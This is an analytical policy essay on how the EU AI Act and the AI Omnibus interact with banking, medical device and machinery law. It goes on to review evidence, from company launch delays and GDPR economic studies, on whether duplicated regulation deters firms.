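A bank or medical device maker that builds a product on someone else's AI model carries most of the legal responsibility for that product. The Code applies only to the model's developer. The bank or device maker must follow the law of its own sector and, if the product is high-risk, the AI Act's high-risk rules. Because it did not train the model, it needs the developer's help to answer some of its regulators' questions.

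### What the developer owes downstream firms

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers to give downstream firms documentation that helps those firms meet their own obligations under the Act. The article does not mention the firms' obligations under banking or medical device law.

The AI Omnibus gave downstream firms a second source of help. Article 25(4) already required the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, and the European Parliament and Council added suppliers of AI models. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. A company that breaches this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and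 in August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

Some firms will start from a finished chatbot instead of a model. A bank that turns a chatbot into a credit-scoring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then disclose known limitations and give the bank technical documentation and access for testing. These duties don't apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody may change its chatbot into a high-risk system. Many companies will probably include this prohibition in their standard terms.

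### The European Banking Authority's comparison

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes common rules and guidelines for the EU's bank supervisors. Its 2025 market survey, *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector*, found that 92% of EU banks were using AI and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. The 92% figure covers every kind of AI, including systems much simpler than large language models.

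In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with banking and payment rules on governance, risk management, IT security and consumer credit. It focused on tools that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The EBA found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, but it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two sets of rules.

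A bank can obey both laws because they don't contradict each other, but complying with one does not necessarily satisfy the other. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* makes this point, and adds that banks are still unsure whether some statistical techniques count as AI, so they make cautious assumptions. An older scorecard may not count as AI, though a tool that runs on a large language model clearly does.

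The EBA compared legal texts, so its work also cannot show how well banks follow existing rules. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has looked at that more directly. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, it found only a few banks that applied data management standards effectively and adapted them to AI models. It is also interested in possible weaknesses in how banks manage risks from outside suppliers. A bank with such weaknesses would have to improve its controls even without the AI Act, so not all of that work should be counted as a cost of the Act.

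### The AI Act's allowances for banks

The Act's legislators expected the overlap with banking law and wrote several allowances into the articles:

- A bank that follows the governance rules in financial law automatically meets most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its work. It must still add procedures for risk management, monitoring after launch and serious incidents.
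- If a bank uses a high-risk system, its existing governance also satisfies the duty to monitor that system.
- The bank keeps the technical documentation and logs with the records it already holds under financial law.
- The financial supervisor normally enforces the high-risk rules too, so the bank does not have to deal with an additional authority.

These allowances save more work than anything in the Code, because they specify which existing duties count and are binding on the authority that checks those duties. They apply only to financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial law. A bank that develops its own credit-scoring tool can therefore rely on procedures it already has, while a software start-up that sells the same tool to banks needs a full quality management system. The AI Omnibus does let small and medium-sized companies without corporate partners simplify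 parts of that system.

### DORA's rules for technology suppliers

DORA, which sets the deadlines for banks to report incidents, also has detailed rules on buying technology. A model that a bank uses through a programming interface almost certainly counts as an IT service under DORA. The bank remains fully responsible for complying with financial law, whatever technology it buys.

Before signing a contract, the bank must check whether the supplier is suitable and whether the contract would make the bank too dependent on one company. It must keep a register of all its IT contracts for its supervisor. Each contract must cover matters such as where the supplier stores data, how the supplier will help during an incident and when the bank may end the contract.

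The requirements are stricter if the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances or services. The supplier must then let the bank and the bank's supervisor inspect and audit it, and must warn the bank of developments that could seriously affect the service. The bank needs a plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its business. Leaving can be difficult if the bank has tested its product with only one model, because another model may give different answers to the same prompts.

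DORA therefore gives banks bargaining power that the Code does not. A developer that refuses an audit clause cannot sell its model to any EU bank for a critical function. Small banks may still struggle to get better terms than the developer's standard contract offers, but the developer has good reason to make that contract satisfy DORA, because every other bank will ask for the same clauses.

The EU's financial authorities also supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that only develops AI models. These three groups have signed the Code, so they may have to explain their security to financial authorities for their cloud services and to the AI Office for their models. They could use the same evidence about data centres and staff access in both audits,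 but neither law requires the authorities to accept each other's findings.

If a bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, there may be no continuing service and therefore no supplier covered by DORA. The bank can inspect the model and keep using the same version, but it has no supplier to ask for help when something goes wrong.

### A credit-scoring tool on a purchased model

Suppose a bank wants to use a developer's model to score loan applicants from their account statements. The tool is high-risk because it evaluates the creditworthiness of individuals. If the bank used the same model only to detect fraud or to score companies, these particular rules would not apply.

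| Task | What the bank does under other laws | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | DORA clauses on audits, data and leaving the supplier | Information and technical access for the high-risk rules |
| Governance | Internal controls and approval of new tools | Procedures for AI risks, monitoring and serious incidents |
| Testing | Checks whether scores predict who will repay | Tests of robustness and of bias against groups of people |
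| Records | Credit files and IT records | Technical documentation and automatic logs, in the same archive |
| Rejected applicants | An explanation and human review under consumer credit law | Usually nothing |

The bank can put both sets of contract terms into one agreement, since it negotiates them with the same company. In the last row, the AI Act avoids duplication by giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions only where no other EU law already provides one. The AI Omnibus also reworded Article 27(4), which now lets the bank refer to relevant sections of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights impact assessment, or copy them in.

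Bias is the hardest part of the example. The bank can run the tool on past applications and check whether women or people from certain neighbourhoods get lower scores than other applicants with similar finances. To check for ethnic bias, it may need data on ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The AI Act allows the use of such data if nothing else would work, under conditions that include strict access controls and deletion afterwards.

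If the bias comes from the model, the bank can adjust its prompts, correct the scores or choose another model, but it cannot retrain the original. The AI Omnibus extended the permission to use sensitive data to model developers, but expressly did not require them to look for bias. The developer may therefore correct the problem for all its customers, or leave each bank to find it separately.

### Medical devices: what the maker can merge

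National authorities have already explained how the AI Act applies alongside the EU's regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national representatives, answers 36 questions on the subject in *MDCG 2025-6* (MDCG, 2025), non-binding guidance that the AI Board also endorsed.

A device that is an AI system, or has one as a safety component, falls under the high-risk rules if a notified body must assess it. Notified bodies are independent organisations that certify products before sale. Most medical AI needs their approval, but the simplest devices do not.

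The guidance strongly encourages makers to add the AI Act's requirements to the procedures they already have. The table summarises how far they can do so.

| Subject | What the maker can merge | What the AI Act adds or treats separately |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | One file for both laws | Details of data, design choices and computing resources |
| Quality management | One system | Procedures for data, record-keeping and human oversight |
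| Risk management | One process for the device's whole life | Risks to fundamental rights, from biased data and from AI's lack of robustness |
| Certification | One procedure under device law | The notified body also checks the AI requirements |
| Monitoring after sale | One plan, if it protects people equally well | Interactions with other AI systems |
| Data | Clinical data that represent the patients | Rules for the data used to train, validate and test the AI |
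| Logs | Storage with other records | Automatic recording of events |
| Changes to the device | One procedure for managing them | A separate legal test of when a change requires a new assessment |

Most of the additions require new work on the device itself. A maker that has never recorded how its software behaves in use must build that function, whether it keeps one file or two. The merged file mainly saves the maker from describing the device twice and paying for two certification procedures.

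The AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can supervise them, but MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow intervention at critical moments if stopping would endanger the patient. Adding a stop button to meet the oversight requirement could therefore make a device more dangerous, so the guidance leaves the degree of human control to the risk assessment.

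The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so their makers cannot use its presumption of conformity with the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. They have to show compliance through their device and AI documentation instead.

One answer in the guidance is out of date. It treated each unit of a device separately, so a maker still selling an old design would have had to comply once the high-risk rules applied. Under the AI Omnibus, new units of an unchanged design are exempt if the maker lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules applied. The exemption ends if the maker significantly changes the design.

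### When the model inside a device changes

*MDCG 2025-6* does not discuss devices that run on another company's general-purpose model. One example would be software that reads patients' notes and suggests diagnoses. Its maker can test the finished product on clinical cases without knowing much about the model's training, and device law already requires this testing. The maker would find it much harder to show that the training data met the AI Act's standards, because the model's developer may have collected the data from billions of web pages.

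The Act is unclear about whether a maker that builds a high-risk system on a purchased model must meet Article 10's standards for training data. Those standards apply in full if developing the system involves training a model, and otherwise only to the test data. A maker that only writes prompts for the model can argue that it trained nothing. A regulator could reply that the system still contains a trained model, even if another company trained it.

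The maker's reading is more workable, because the regulator's would effectively exclude large purchased models from high-risk products. That is hard to reconcile with a law that requires developers to help the firms that build such products. But if the Commission accepts the maker's reading in its guidelines, it should also expect thorough tests on the relevant patients, because they would be the main protection against bad training data.

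Updates are a more practical problem. A developer may replace its model several times a year, while a device maker has certified its product with one version. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. MDCG left open how closely the Act's test for a substantial modification will match the one in device law. The maker can avoid a new assessment for changes that it described in advance and the notified body approved, but it cannot easily describe a model that the developer has not yet built. The safest course is to keep using the certified version. The Code does not oblige the developer to keep that version available, so the maker needs a contract clause that guarantees access to it.

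#### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

Hospitals that meet certain conditions may build devices for their own use without involving a notified body. According to the MDCG, such devices are not high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital could therefore build the same diagnostic software on the same model and use it on its own patients without following the high-risk rules. Device law still requires the hospital to make the software safe, and the AI Act's bans still apply.

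The exemption makes sense for a tool that a hospital's specialists designed for a rare disease. It makes less sense for software that handles thousands of ordinary cases a month, because a wrong diagnosis is equally dangerous to a patient whoever made the software. The hospital also has no right under Article 25(4) to a written agreement with the model's supplier, because that provision covers only high-risk systems. The MDCG acknowledged the risks and promised further guidance.

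### Machinery moves to its own law

The AI Omnibus treats machinery differently from medical devices. The difference depends on Annex I of the AI Act, which lists product safety laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, follow the high-risk rules directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Legislators or the Commission have to write the Act's requirements into the law for each of those sectors.

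The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, gives an autonomous anti-collision device as an example of the AI involved. The maker of such a device will follow only the Machinery Regulation for its technical requirements.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. The text requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Until technical standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

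The solution removes the need to read two laws together, but if the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to machinery in the meantime. Machines would still have to be safe under the Machinery Regulation, though without specific requirements on matters such as training data. A delay is quite possible, since late technical standards were one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

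The AI Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component for all products. AI that only assists users, improves performance or automates a task is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Many uses of language models in factories will probably fall outside the new definition. A chatbot that helps an operator find a page in the manual would not be high-risk, but one that explains how to clear a jammed blade might be, because a wrong answer could injure someone.

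#### What machine builders lose

The move also weakens machine builders' claims on the companies that supply their models. Article 25(4) no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, so the AI Act does not entitle a machine builder to a written agreement with its model supplier. The Commission also does not have to reflect Article 25(4) in the Machinery Regulation.

The developer must still provide documentation under Article 53(1)(b). But the article's reference to obligations under the AI Act is of little use to a machine builder that now has hardly any. The builder can ask for enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but cannot easily insist on facts it needs only for the Machinery Regulation. The legislators removed an overlap for machine builders but, apparently unintentionally, made it harder for them to get information from developers.

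The Commission could partly fix this by writing precise documentation requirements into the new machinery rules. Machine builders would then know what documentation to demand in their contracts, though a developer could still decline to sell on those terms.

### Equivalent rules in other product sectors

For products that remain in Section A, the AI Omnibus lets the Commission limit individual requirements of the AI Act through delegated acts. These are secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The first are due by 2 August 2027.

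The Commission may limit a requirement only if the sector's law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and if overall protection under the AI Act does not fall. The Commission must specify which AI systems and requirements are covered and under what conditions, which essentially produces a legally binding duty-by-duty map. Judging by *MDCG 2025-6*, parts of the quality management rules would be good candidates for limitation in medical devices, but automatic logging would not, because the guidance treats it as something the AI Act adds.

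The power covers most duties of the makers of high-risk products, but not the Chapter V duties of model developers. It does not help banks either, since it covers only AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to, and credit scoring is high-risk because of how people use it.

Two other measures may help sooner or more widely. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on merging AI procedures with those under product law. It must also ask Europe's standards bodies for standards that let a maker comply with both laws together. A good joint standard might save companies more than the delegated acts, because engineers could follow one document even where both laws still apply in full.

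### Whether each sector should have its own AI rules

Medical device makers wanted the same treatment as machinery. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying device law, according to the European Parliament (2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the proposal would move devices to Section B, so the high-risk requirements would apply only if the Commission adopted an act applying them. Parliament supported the move by a large majority in March 2026, as Medical Device Network reported. But in the AI Omnibus negotiations, the Council insisted on keeping both laws and prevailed.

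*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the trade association MedTech Europe, argues that the danger to a patient is inseparable from the device, so one law should deal with it. Its example is software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker must already prove that the software works clinically and monitor it after sale, and MedTech Europe says a separate procedure for the AI would add no meaningful safety check.

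The argument for one law is reasonable, but the example exaggerates the duplication. The AI Act does not require a separate certification procedure for such software, because the notified body checks both sets of requirements under device law. MDCG says that device law does not explicitly address AI-specific risks. Industry's stronger complaint is that device makers will have to wait if few notified bodies qualify under the AI Act. Bodies that certify devices must apply for designation under the Act by January 2028. The AI Omnibus is meant to prevent delays through a single application and assessment where the sector's law provides for them.

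Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the move. The group warned that medical AI would still be labelled "high-risk" but would have no meaningful obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. This danger is greatest if the old rules end before the new ones begin. Machinery has a fixed date and a list of requirements to carry over. A similar date and list for medical devices would answer much of the criticism, provided the Commission kept to them.

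Separate rules may also become inconsistent as different officials update them at different times. A company could use one vision model in a forklift, a toy and a surgical device, and three sets of rules would then determine how it tests for the same flaw. Some differences are sensible, since a surgeon and a child use products differently, but the rules may also require different tests where the risk from the flaw is the same.

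The dispute continues in the negotiations on device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The Council has since agreed its own position, which includes plans to streamline the rules for devices with AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). If devices move to Section B, their makers could lose the right to a supplier agreement, as machine builders have.

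### When the developer's documentation is too thin

For many downstream firms, the Code's Model Documentation Form will be the most detailed description of a model they receive. The form follows the AI Act's lists of minimum information, which are shorter for downstream firms than for authorities. The table compares the items for downstream firms with the information banks and medical device makers may need.

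| What the firm needs to know | Does the form help? | Where else it can look |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, input formats and how to integrate the model | Yes | The developer's technical manuals |
| Kinds and sources of training data | In general terms | The public training-data summary |
| How the developer looked for bias in the data | No, only authorities see this | A request to the developer, or its own tests |
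| How accurate the model is for its patients or borrowers | No | Its own tests |
| Where data go, and how to leave the supplier | No | A contract under DORA, if it is a bank |
| How long a version will remain available | No | A contract |

Some of these omissions are unavoidable. A developer with thousands of customers cannot know how well its model reads Portuguese hospital notes, and the hospital's supplier is better placed to find out. The omission of the item on bias is avoidable, because the developer has already written that information for the authorities. If the Code also marked the item for downstream firms, each bank could start its own tests with the problems the developer found. The developer could leave out trade secrets, which Article 53 protects.

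Until then, a firm can ask signatories for more information, which they have committed to provide if the firm needs it to comply with the AI Act. A bank can therefore justify a question about bias by citing its duties for high-risk AI systems, and can also show the answer to its financial supervisor. This does not work for questions that arise only under sector law, such as whether a device maker can keep a certified version for ten years.

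Developers of open-source models are usually exempt from Article 53(1)(b), but Article 25(4) exempts only open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". A start-up that builds a high-risk system on an open-source model therefore apparently needs a written agreement with the model's developer, who may not know the start-up exists. Perhaps a licence with enough technical information attached could count as the agreement, but this is unclear from the Act, and the Commission should clarify it in its guidelines on Article 25.

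The AI Office could also work with sector regulators on short supplements to the form. The EBA, for instance, could list the ten or so facts about a model that bank supervisors request most often, and developers could provide them once for all banks. Developers that do not sell to banks could ignore the supplement. Supervisors would need to agree not to send their own questionnaires on the same facts, or the supplement would only add another form.

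## Evidence that duplicated rules deter firms from entering or growing in the EU

A large bank can easily handle an additional form, but a start-up with eight employees may have nobody to fill it in. Critics of EU digital law therefore argue that overlapping rules keep small firms out of the market and make large ones launch their products elsewhere first. There is good evidence that a single strict law can reduce investment and delay launches, but hardly any that separates the cost of duplication from the cost of the rules themselves.

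### How repeated work could keep a firm out

Compliance is partly a fixed cost, which does not depend on how much a firm sells. A developer has to write a copyright policy whether it has a thousand customers or ten million. Larger firms spend more in total. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. But a large firm can spread that cost over far more sales, which is why Graux and colleagues expect overlapping rules to hurt European start-ups more than multinationals.

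A firm that doesn't know what an authority will accept may wait for guidance, losing sales in the meantime. Each additional regulator makes a delay more likely. If three authorities each have an independent 80% chance of answering on time, the chance that all three do is about 51%.

The cost of complying with a law is easily confused with the cost of doing the same work twice. Suppose a company must follow a privacy law and an AI law to sell a product in the EU. Complying with the privacy law costs €100,000 a year. Complying with the AI law costs €80,000 a year, of which €30,000 pays for repeating work already done under the privacy law.

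| | Both laws as they stand | Both laws, with shared work done once | AI law repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | €180,000 | €150,000 | €100,000 |
| Share of a start-up's €2 million revenue | 9% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Share of a large company's €2 billion revenue | 0.009% | 0.0075% | 0.005% |

A company will enter the market if it expects to earn more there than it spends on compliance. One that expects €200,000 a year before compliance costs will enter in any case, and one that expects €120,000 will enter only if legislators repeal the AI law. Ending the duplication changes the decision only for companies that expect between €150,000 and €180,000, and nobody knows how many real companies do. Repeal would bring in more companies, but it would also remove whatever protection people get from the €50,000 of work that isn't duplicated.

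### Products that companies delayed or withheld

The best-known evidence comes from large American companies that brought AI products to the EU late or not at all. The table lists five such decisions and Meta's refusal to sign the Code.

| Decision | Law the company blamed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Meta holds back its AI assistant, 2024 | GDPR | Launched in the EU in March 2025 |
| Meta withholds Llama models that process images, 2024 | Mainly the GDPR | The terms for Llama 4 in 2025 kept the exclusion |
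| Apple delays Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025 |
| OpenAI delays a ChatGPT voice feature, 2024 | None clearly, though the press suspected the AI Act | Release announced in October 2024 |
| Meta refuses to sign the Code, 2025 | The Code itself, as going beyond the AI Act | Still not a signatory |
| Apple withholds Siri AI from iPhones and iPads, 2026 | Digital Markets Act | Still unavailable in October 2026 |

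None of the companies in these cases gave duplication as its reason. Meta came closest when it complained about European regulation as a whole, but it didn't name any work it had to do twice.

#### Meta's assistant and its Llama models

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that it wanted to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. Meta paused the plan in June after the regulator raised concerns. Fratta (2024) wrote for Meta in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* that without local data the company could offer only "a second-rate experience", so it would not launch its assistant in Europe for the time being.

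The regulator then requested the EDPB's opinion on AI models to get a common European answer, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meta revised its plans and scheduled the training to start on 27 May 2025. It gave users a longer notice period and an easier objection form, and improved its measures for removing identifying details from the data. It also updated its assessments of its legitimate interest, the impact on data protection, and whether the new use of the posts was compatible with the original one. All three assessments come from the GDPR, so a company may have to describe the same project several times under one law.

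Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025, a year and a half after its American launch. In *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), Meta blamed the delay on Europe's "complex regulatory system". The launch came two months before Meta was due to begin training on Europeans' posts, so the company could evidently offer a product without them, though at first only a chat function in six languages. The dispute over training data therefore explains only part of the delay.

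Britain is a useful comparison because it kept nearly the same data protection law when it left the EU. Its regulator had also made requests about the training, but Meta launched its assistant there in October 2024, five months earlier than in the EU, according to Euronews (2025). A Meta representative discussing the Llama models told Axios that British regulators had been clearer about what the law required. This suggests that a regulator's speed and clarity can matter as much as the strictness of the law. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Britain has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act.

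The exclusion in the Llama licences may have done more harm to European firms than the assistant's late arrival. The terms for the image-processing models in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 grant no rights to people who live in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Europeans may still use products that others build on these models. An American start-up can therefore build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris, but a French competitor cannot legally build the same app. Downstream firms lost access to a free component because of a data protection dispute to which they were not a party.

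Meta's refusal to sign the Code is weak evidence that duplicated rules deter firms from entering the EU market, because signing is voluntary and Meta complained about additional duties rather than duplicated ones.

#### Apple's assistant on iPhones and Macs

In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not release Apple Intelligence and two other features in the EU that year. In a statement reproduced by the law firm Macfarlanes, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act's interoperability rules, which require the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with their own. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the decision "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already".

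The dispute resumed two years later over Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, EU regulators had accepted none of the company's proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reported that there was no date for a European launch on iPhones and iPads.

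Apple does offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to an assistant on a Mac as much as to one on a phone, so neither can explain its absence from the iPhone. The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the Digital Markets Act, but not the Mac's. This makes Apple's account that a single law is responsible more plausible than the explanation that the combined burden of many digital laws was too great.

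It is unclear whether Apple could have complied. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple, sees the delay as a way of putting pressure on the Commission. Gurman thought in October that the delay would last at least five more months. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) notes that users in China also have to wait.

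#### The limits of company announcements

Outsiders can also blame the wrong law. When OpenAI held back ChatGPT's advanced voice mode from Europe in 2024, journalists pointed to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that this ban covers only workplaces and education, so its connection to the feature was unclear. OpenAI announced the European release that October, although the ban had not changed.

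Announcements by very large companies are also a poor test of the fixed-cost theory. Apple and Meta can easily afford to write a report twice, and they benefit if public frustration weakens a law they dislike. The theory predicts that duplication mainly deters small companies, but start-ups that drop their European plans seldom announce it.

### What economists have measured since the GDPR

Studies of the GDPR come closer to capturing these missing companies because they rely on data from thousands of firms rather than on company announcements.

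#### Venture investment

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in the United States and the rest of the world, using two databases of deals from January 2014 to April 2019. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the EU. This assumes that investment in the EU and the comparison group would have moved in parallel without the GDPR.

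After the GDPR began to apply, the number of monthly tech investment deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The relative fall was 31% for companies that depended heavily on data and 30.3% for companies up to three years old. It was also larger for companies that sold to consumers. The effects were strongest in the first six months, though some lasted into the next six.

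European investment can fall relative to American investment without shrinking. If European deals had stayed at 100 a month while American deals rose from 100 to 135, the relative fall would also be about 26%. Over the longer term, venture capital investment in European start-ups nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2025, according to the Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that don't, which helps to exclude causes that affected all European start-ups equally. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by a relative 19.2%. American investors also led fewer rounds there. Investors may find it harder to judge a legal risk from abroad, and a start-up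 that loses an experienced lead investor loses advice as well as money.

#### Apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of the available apps and a 47.2% fall in the number of new apps per quarter to the GDPR.

In their model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds its fixed development cost. The GDPR raises the cost and may lower the revenue, so developers drop their least promising ideas. This does harm mainly because developers often don't know which apps will succeed. The number of apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps, so some of the missing ones would probably have been popular. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, consumers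 would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. This figure leaves out some of the value of better privacy.

A response by researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR caused the disappearances. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied, its store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple had always removed old apps regularly, and its store had no comparable drop. Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Google store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had made a third of the world's apps unprofitable.

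The objection is strong for apps that left the store but weaker for apps that never entered it. Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in Apple's store fell by about half too, which a clean-up by Google cannot explain. A crowded market might explain it, but this is hard to test. The GDPR covers apps from anywhere in the world that handle Europeans' data, so there is no large group of similar, unaffected apps for comparison.

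Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. 85% listed "administrative burdens" as a challenge of complying with the GDPR, and 48% listed additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are direct evidence that a law can deter small firms, and they may understate the effect, since developers who had already given up could not take part. But "administrative burdens" could refer to duplicated requirements or to a single lengthy one.

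#### Data and computing

Demirer and colleagues used a large cloud computing company's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the European firms' data storage had fallen by 26% and their use of computing power by 15%, relative to the American firms.

From these choices, they estimate that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive for the average firm. The increase was 28% for software companies and 15% for manufacturers, and it was larger for small firms than for large ones. Because data are a minor part of what most firms spend, total variable production costs rose by only 0.6% in software and less than 0.2% in services and manufacturing. Across the industries in the study, the increase totals €18.1 billion a year.

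The estimate covers the running costs of firms that stayed in business. It excludes the one-off cost of setting up a compliance programme, which is most likely to deter a new firm. The effect on entry could therefore be large even if the effect on production costs is small.

#### What the GDPR studies reveal about overlap

All these studies measure the effect of one law. Before the GDPR, each member state had its own version of an older data protection directive, so a company active in several countries had to learn several sets of rules. The GDPR replaced most of these differences with common rules. This reduced duplication, but investment still fell relative to the United States. The most likely causes are the content of the new duties and uncertainty about how authorities would enforce them.

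This uncertainty is the studies' closest link to the subject of overlap. Jia and colleagues suggest that investors may have hesitated because enforcement could differ between national authorities. They offer this as one of several possible explanations and did not test it. If it is right, having several supervisors can deter investors even when all of them apply the same text. The problem could be worse for a model developer that answers to the AI Office, a data protection authority and a cybersecurity authority, because those authorities also apply different texts.

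### Estimates of the AI Act's cost and the Draghi report

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act predate the final law. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's own cost study, replied that this was an exaggeration because only a small share of AI systems would count as high-risk and many firms already did some of the required work as good practice.

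Both sides were discussing a draft without the rules for general-purpose models, so neither estimate includes the cost of following the Code. The headline figure also did not separate new work from repeated work. The high-risk rules that dominated the debate do not apply yet, so their cost can only be forecast. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that postponing them was "more cosmetic than real" because the requirements themselves are too demanding. If she is right, removing duplicated paperwork would not solve the main problem either.

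Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the most influential case against the regulatory burden in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He argued that companies' combined compliance duties divert resources from research to documentation. He counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and reported that over 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment.

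The number of laws and regulators doesn't measure how much compliance work companies repeat. The 60% figure covers regulation of every kind, and a company that calls regulation an obstacle may invest anyway. Draghi has since cited research finding that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%. Demirer and colleagues found a similar increase, but they also found that total production costs rose by less than 1%.

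Industry groups and some think tanks have built on his argument. *Seizing the AI Opportunity* (2026), by the German internet industry association eco, notes that EU labour productivity has fallen from about 95% of the American level thirty years ago to below 80%. That decline began long before the GDPR, let alone the AI Act, so digital regulation cannot be the original cause. ECIPE's *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth* argues that a complex web of rules is a major reason many European firms are slow to adopt tools such as cloud services and business software. This narrower claim fits the timing better.

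### Capital, market size and talent

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, rejects the view that strict digital laws explain Europe's weakness in technology. In her own summary of the article, Bradford, a law professor, names five other causes:

- languages, cultures and national laws divide the European market, so companies struggle to grow across borders;
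- European start-ups can find early funding but often depend on American investors later;
- harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks;
- immigration policy does little to attract foreign talent;
- rigid labour markets make it costly to hire and dismiss staff.

Her example of market size is Amazon, which began by selling English-language books to a huge domestic market. A European bookseller would have had to start again in each language. She also notes that 55% of American start-ups worth over a billion dollars have an immigrant founder.

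These causes explain a decades-old gap better than digital regulation does. But they cannot explain a change that began in May 2018, because Europe's languages and bankruptcy laws were much the same before and after that month. Bradford may therefore be right about the gap as a whole, and Jia and colleagues may be right that the GDPR made part of it worse.

Bradford's position is also closer to the complaint about duplication than it first appears. According to the law journal Jotwell, she blames the complexity of regulation, which results from differences between member states, more than its strictness. A company that has to prove the same thing to several national authorities faces both fragmentation and duplication. Her remedy includes completing the digital single market, which would remove some repeated work without weakening the rules.

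Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much each of several factors contributed to the gap between European and American spending on research and development. Regulation accounted for about 2% of the gap, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The fragmentation of capital markets accounted for 51%, the mix of industries for 48% and public research spending for 34%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the causes are related.

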